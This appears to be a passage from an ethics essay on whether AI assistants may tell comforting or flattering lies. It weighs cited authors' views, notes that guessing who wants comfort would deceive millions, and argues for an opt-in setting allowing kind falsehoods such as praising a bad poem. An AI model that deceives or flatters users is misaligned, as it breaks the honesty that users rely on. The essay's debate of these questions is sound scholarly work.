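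Babel and colleagues would allow some deception of this kind. They suggest that an exercise coach might say "I believe in you!", and that a system talking to someone on a ledge might say it would miss them. They would restrict the second kind, where a machine claims to have feelings, to rare cases such as those where a life is at stake. Ross would allow a lie in those cases too. These examples give less support to deceiving people to comfort them when much less is at stake.

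If smaller cases are left to the assistant, it has to guess who wants comfort. If it guesses correctly for 95% of 100 million users, it still lies to five million people who wanted the truth, and hardly any of them will find out and complain. Tarsney opposes paternalism by AI systems for the related reason that somebody has to decide which false beliefs are good for people, and in effect that would be the developer or a regulator.

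Users could instead decide for themselves. An assistant might have a setting, off by default, that permits kind falsehoods when nothing practical is at stake. Someone who turned it on would be like Mara if she had told her family a year earlier to say whatever was kind. Users who left it off could still trust what the assistant told them. The experiments with requested code give some hope that training a model for such a setting wouldn't make it dishonest elsewhere. The Model Spec already allows something close to this, since it lets users lift the ban on lying.

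A setting that lets an assistant tell flattering lies would work best for people who forgot they had turned it on. Someone who remembers will know that the assistant might have said "your poem is beautiful" even if the poem were bad, which takes away much of the pleasure. Someone who has forgotten gets the full pleasure and a false belief, though they did once agree to be deceived. It is hard to say whether that consent still applies months later, and developers could make the question easier by periodically asking people whether they want to keep the setting on.
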